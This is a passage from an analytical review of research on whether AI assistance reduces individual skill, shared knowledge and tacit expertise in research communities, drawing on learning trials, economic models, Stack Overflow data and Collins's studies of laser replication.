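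The same thing can happen to professionals. In a randomised trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to learn a programming library that was new to them. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Fan notes that the AI group didn't finish significantly faster either. Screen recordings showed that engineers who delegated the work to AI tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who used it to understand the work tended to keep up with the group without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect how capable or curious they were.

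Other trials found that AI helps people learn. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer service agents who received suggested replies from an AI. During outages, agents who had been using the system still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, presumably because they had picked up some of the good replies they saw. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave some students access to AI while they studied and then tested everyone without it. Access raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and a smaller gain remained a week later. More students with AI access broke the rules on the first test, which could have inflated the result. The gain fell only to 0.24 when students caught by proctors were excluded,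 but to 0.15 when those who admitted breaking the rules were excluded.

### Which uses go with loss and which with learning

These results conflict less when we consider whether the person or the AI did the thinking. According to Fan, the gains in Contractor and Reyes's trial were concentrated among students who had the AI explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people in total, AI help lowered people's later performance without it, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, 968 participants practised empathic communication themselves while the AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation.

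People seem to learn less when they get an answer before they have tried to find one, and to learn when they make an attempt and the AI explains or criticises it. Most of these trials, though, compare people who chose to use AI differently. Bastani's is an exception because it randomly assigned students to get solutions or hints. Making people struggle is not always best, because beginners often need to be told what is wrong. Alsaiari and colleagues found that students who received only prompts to reflect revised their work less often than those who received direct advice.

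The same difficulty affects studies of people outside the classroom. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), some people solving logic puzzles asked an AI for help. Later, with no AI available, those who had asked solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice pattern suggested heavy AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of users who had reached elite contests. Yao attributes the difference to contests without AI, which let through people who had used it to practise more effectively and kept out those who had used it to avoid practising. If so, the elite group shows that heavy users can become very good, but not how many of them will.

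### Researchers' own skill

None of these experiments tested scientists on their own research with the AI taken away. The colonoscopy studies come closest to measuring established experts, but spotting a growth on a screen is a narrow task that a doctor repeats thousands of times. The work of a historian judging whether a document is genuine or a chemist planning a synthesis varies much more from case to case, and it has no equivalent of a detection rate to measure the ideas they miss.

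The trials on learning may be relevant to senior researchers too. Fan points out that being a learner depends on the subject, so a professional who takes up an unfamiliar tool is a beginner again. A geneticist who asks AI to do the statistics that a co-author used to do is in this position, and this is the use of AI that promises to relieve the burden of knowledge. The geneticist's skill in genetics is probably safe for now, since nothing in the colonoscopy studies shows that long-practised skills quickly disappear. But if the AI simply delivers the analysis each time, the geneticist may know no more statistics after ten papers than after the first.

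Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee that a researcher will catch the AI's mistakes, either. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers gave ten correct suggestions to win the readers' trust, then made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real system would have. The most experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers, who knew how to read a mammogram, got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

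## Whether research communities lose shared and tacit expertise

A researcher who trusts a wrong suggestion from an AI does little harm if colleagues notice the mistake. They can notice it only if the community still knows the subject well, which depends on people continuing to learn it and share what they learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which each person uses AI sensibly and the community still ends up knowing less.

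### How good advice can run down shared knowledge

In the model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People learn both by working on their own problems. They only want to solve those problems, but their effort also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants a working program, while a public write-up of the fix would mostly help other people.

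The AI gives each person advice about their own case. As the advice improves, people have less reason to make the effort themselves, so they also add less to general knowledge. Each contribution is so small that nobody notices any harm from withholding their own. The shared stock then changes from one period to the next as follows:

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (Xₜ + λIeₜ)]

Xₜ is the stock of general knowledge in period t, measured as precision, so a higher Xₜ means people are less uncertain. eₜ is each person's effort, I is the size of the community that pools what it learns, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds to the stock. Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Such changes, like the appearance of a new disease, make old knowledge less useful.

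Suppose the stock is 2, people add 2 in each period, and Σ² is 0.25. Their effort raises the stock to 4 and change in the world brings it back to 2, so every period starts at 2. If people add only 1 each period, the stock falls to about 1.7 in the next period and settles at about 1.6. In the model it would fall further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own case and so make even less effort.

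The drop in learning effort depends on the effort elasticity, the percentage by which learning effort changes when its reward changes by one percent. If the reward falls by 10%, effort falls by about 19% at an elasticity of 2 (0.9² = 0.81) and by about 41% at an elasticity of 5 (0.9⁵ = 0.59).

General knowledge can get trapped at zero only if the elasticity exceeds 4. When the stock is already very small and it halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter as much effort, but the reward for effort also falls by about 30%. At an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is a smaller drop than the drop in the effort needed, so the stock eventually recovers. At an elasticity of 5, their effort falls to 18% of its previous level, which is a larger drop than the drop in the effort needed, so the stock keeps shrinking.

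Above 4, a community that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it if the AI's advice isn't too accurate, but one that starts below a tipping point loses it. Better advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community loses all its general knowledge. Below 4, better advice still lowers the level at which general knowledge settles, but there is no tipping point. As advice improves, welfare may rise at first because the advice helps people directly. Once the advice is accurate enough, welfare falls, and it approaches zero, the value of having no information at all, as the advice becomes perfect.

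Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice, after a temporary moratorium if the stock of knowledge has already fallen too far. They also find that pooling knowledge across a larger community always helps. Pooling seems much more practical, since no company wants to make its own product less accurate.

### The assumptions behind depletion

The model's seemingly absurd result, that nearly perfect advice could leave people as badly off as no information, depends on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. The AI in the model is like one that gives a doctor full information about a patient but no medical knowledge. Real chatbots supply both, so a patient who knows no pharmacology can benefit when an AI names the right antibiotic. Even Acemoglu and colleagues' example of an AI that chooses investments and trades on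 someone's behalf seems to require general knowledge of markets. The assumption fits research better, because a scientist who receives a correct analysis still has to know what it means and what to study next.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that dividing knowledge into two kinds is too rigid. AI may replace the recall of facts while making people better at framing problems and judging its output, a gain the model cannot represent.

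The stock also shrinks only because the world changes. A proved theorem doesn't go out of date, so Σ² is nearly zero for much of mathematics, and if it is exactly zero, the stock can never fall. In epidemiology, the stock could fall quickly.

The baseline model assumes that AI creates no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most vulnerable assumption and point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures are available to all biologists. They propose adding a term for AI's own contribution. Acemoglu and colleagues had already done something similar in an extension where AI generates "synthetic data" without human effort, which adds a fixed amount to what people contribute in each period. The stock of general knowledge can then no longer settle at zero. Better AI advice still lowers the stock, while more synthetic data raises it.

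Which effect is larger depends on how much AI contributes. In the earlier example, suppose AI advice halves people's contribution from 2 to 1. If AI adds 1, the stock stays at 2, and if AI adds 3, the stock rises to about 2.5. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from Acemoglu's research centre, concludes that shared knowledge will still erode unless AI's contribution is very strong. In mathematics it already is, given the hundreds of open problems that AI has solved. Acemoglu and colleagues name proof checking as an area where AI can create real novelty, but think the baseline is reasonable where checking is slow or costly, as it is in a large part of science.

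Nobody has measured the effort elasticity. A value above 4 would mean that people give up more than a third of their effort when its reward falls by 10%. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that doctors, lawyers or engineers would react so strongly, because licences, liability and reputation keep them learning. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes effort less elastic. Kallel and El Louadi suggest tracking what people contribute in public as firms introduce AI at different times. But this would measure how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, not to the reward for effort, so nobody could compare the result directly with the threshold of 4.

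The threshold is 4 if halving someone's effort halves what they add to general knowledge. If halving their effort cut that contribution to a quarter, the threshold would be 2, and a trap would be much easier to fall into.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike, lives for one period and learns for the same private reward. Real communities have older experts who look after knowledge for the sake of their successors or their own reputation. Robbins calls them grandmothers, after the anthropological theory that humans evolved long lives because older women helped provide for the young. AI advice doesn't remove these experts' reason to work. They would add a constant amount to the equation, as synthetic data does, so the trap at zero would disappear.

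Robbins is right about the mathematics, but if there are few such people, the stock could still settle at a very low level. Their contribution also can't be a constant, because if AI leads young people to learn less now, there will be fewer capable elders in thirty years.

### Fewer public questions from programmers

The clearest sign that people share less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared it with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. These were a Russian and a Chinese programming site, whose users had difficulty accessing ChatGPT, and two sites about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had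 fallen by 25% relative to these sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as new ones, and users rated the remaining posts about as highly as before, so the site lost more than bad questions from beginners.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that by late 2025, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. They also used a language model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. If Python questions also fell by 80%, there were about 28% fewer advanced questions than the earlier trend implied, so their rising share would not mean that people were discussing more hard problems.

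These findings fit the model, but they don't show that programmers as a group know less. When a beginner asks a chatbot a question that others have already answered on the site, no shared knowledge is lost, because the old answers are still online. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that programmers may be reasoning just as hard in private chats and company documents. In that case the knowledge still exists, but other programmers can't read it. This lack of access matters most for advanced questions about new software, which have no old answers online.

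Something similar may be happening on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. *Coding Alone?* reports that individual programmers' output has become less closely linked to how much they take part in public exchanges there. Exchanges between groups have declined less than those within them.

### Know-how that papers leave out

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each generation inherits everything its community has shared. Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied this by interviewing physicists who were trying to copy a new laser. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. The equipment cost no more than about £2,000, and someone who had already built a laser of the simplest type could build another in a few days. Collins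 could easily tell who had succeeded because the laser either worked or didn't.

No laboratory built the laser from published papers or other written instructions alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built a working one. Advice from a well-informed person who had never built one wasn't enough. A language model is in a similar position to that person, because it has learned from what people wrote about a device but has never made one work.

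Collins later described a more extreme case. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. They succeeded only after a group from Glasgow visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team visited Glasgow. One of the Russians' techniques, hanging the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, was too subtle to describe exactly in writing.

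Collins thinks theoretical work also depends on tacit knowledge. Even solving a simple equation relies on an unstated understanding of what one may do with the symbol *x*. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compares learning science to learning a language or a culture. But know-how doesn't always stay with the people who first had it. By 1974 two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, so a laboratory could use one without knowing how to build it.

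### Who learns from whom

If people learn tacit skills by working with experts, what they learn depends on which experts they work with. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models people who live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices do routine work for an expert and acquire that expert's level of skill. The best experts each train several novices, so their methods spread. In the long run, output grows by a factor of n^θ each period, where n is the number of novices per working expert and θ is higher when exceptional experts are more common.

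In Ide's illustrative example, machines take over more of the routine work and n falls from 1.7 to 1.2. With θ at 0.5, growth falls from about 30% to about 10% per period. Output immediately rises by about 68%, because the machines are better at the work and displacing novices allows more experts to produce. But three periods later, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines, and it falls further behind after that.

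In this example, the best experts need fewer novices, so some novices go to weaker experts, learn less and later have less to teach. This happens even though no entry-level jobs disappear. These novices would pay for a place with the best experts, but they have no money and can't borrow against their future skill. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable.

Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves top experts enough time to run more projects and train more novices in total. Ide thinks the evidence so far suggests otherwise, citing a study in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms. But this doesn't show which experts the remaining juniors learn from. A 2006 study by Paul Oyer, though unrelated to AI, provides closer evidence about researchers. It found that economists who entered a weak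 academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions, and their research productivity suffered for years afterwards.

### Whether judging research still requires routine work

These ideas suggest how AI could leave researchers unable to judge the results in their own field. Judging results requires tacit expertise, which people acquire by doing routine work. If AI takes over that work and nothing replaces it as training, the experts will eventually retire without successors who can tell good research from bad.

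Judging results still seems to require expertise, at least where no program can check them. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed and rejected both write-ups. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had worked on the same questions. The study shows that experts could see the problems, but it does not show how much routine work someone must do to become such an expert.

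A community that lost this ability might not notice. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI may overestimate how much they understand, and so produce more research while understanding less of it. They base this on psychological research into how people mistake knowledge they have access to for their own. The paper gives a reason to distrust scientists' confidence in their own understanding, but it does not measure how much understanding they have lost.

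In mathematics, computer-checked proofs replace part of this human judgement, but people still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended and decide which theorems are worth proving. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. If they are right, mathematics could lose the people who understand its theorems even if every theorem is correct.

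Expertise may not have to come from routine work. Collins's physicists learned by building lasers, but some routine tasks teach very little. In the experiments on learning with AI, people did worst when the AI gave them answers, and hints did much less harm. Working near experts also helps. In a study that Ide cites, young software engineers at a large firm received more feedback when they sat with experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. A student could probably skip a lot of drudgery and still become an expert by attempting hard problems alongside someone who can correct the attempts.

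The amount of work AI takes over also depends on the field. AI can now do many of the tasks that students of mathematics, programming and data analysis used to learn from. But a chatbot can't align a laser's mirrors, so a physics student who wants a working laser still has to spend time in the laboratory.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that nothing will replace routine work as training. Science has safely dropped skills before. Kallel and El Louadi note that calculators didn't destroy mathematicians but raised what others expected of them, and they think the long record of false alarms should make us more sceptical of new alarms. But although someone who has forgotten how to work out a square root by hand can still check a calculator's answer by squaring it, an AI's data analysis is hard to check without the skill that the AI replaced.

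Students can still learn from problems that have already been solved. Undergraduates prove theorems that others proved centuries ago, and a doctoral student could redo an analysis that an AI finished in an hour. But supervisors used to get useful work in return for their teaching, and if AI does that work better, they must either teach for its own sake or be paid to do so. Universities already pay people to teach, so the ten algebraists could keep training successors even after AI took over their students' first problems, if their departments thought it worth the money.
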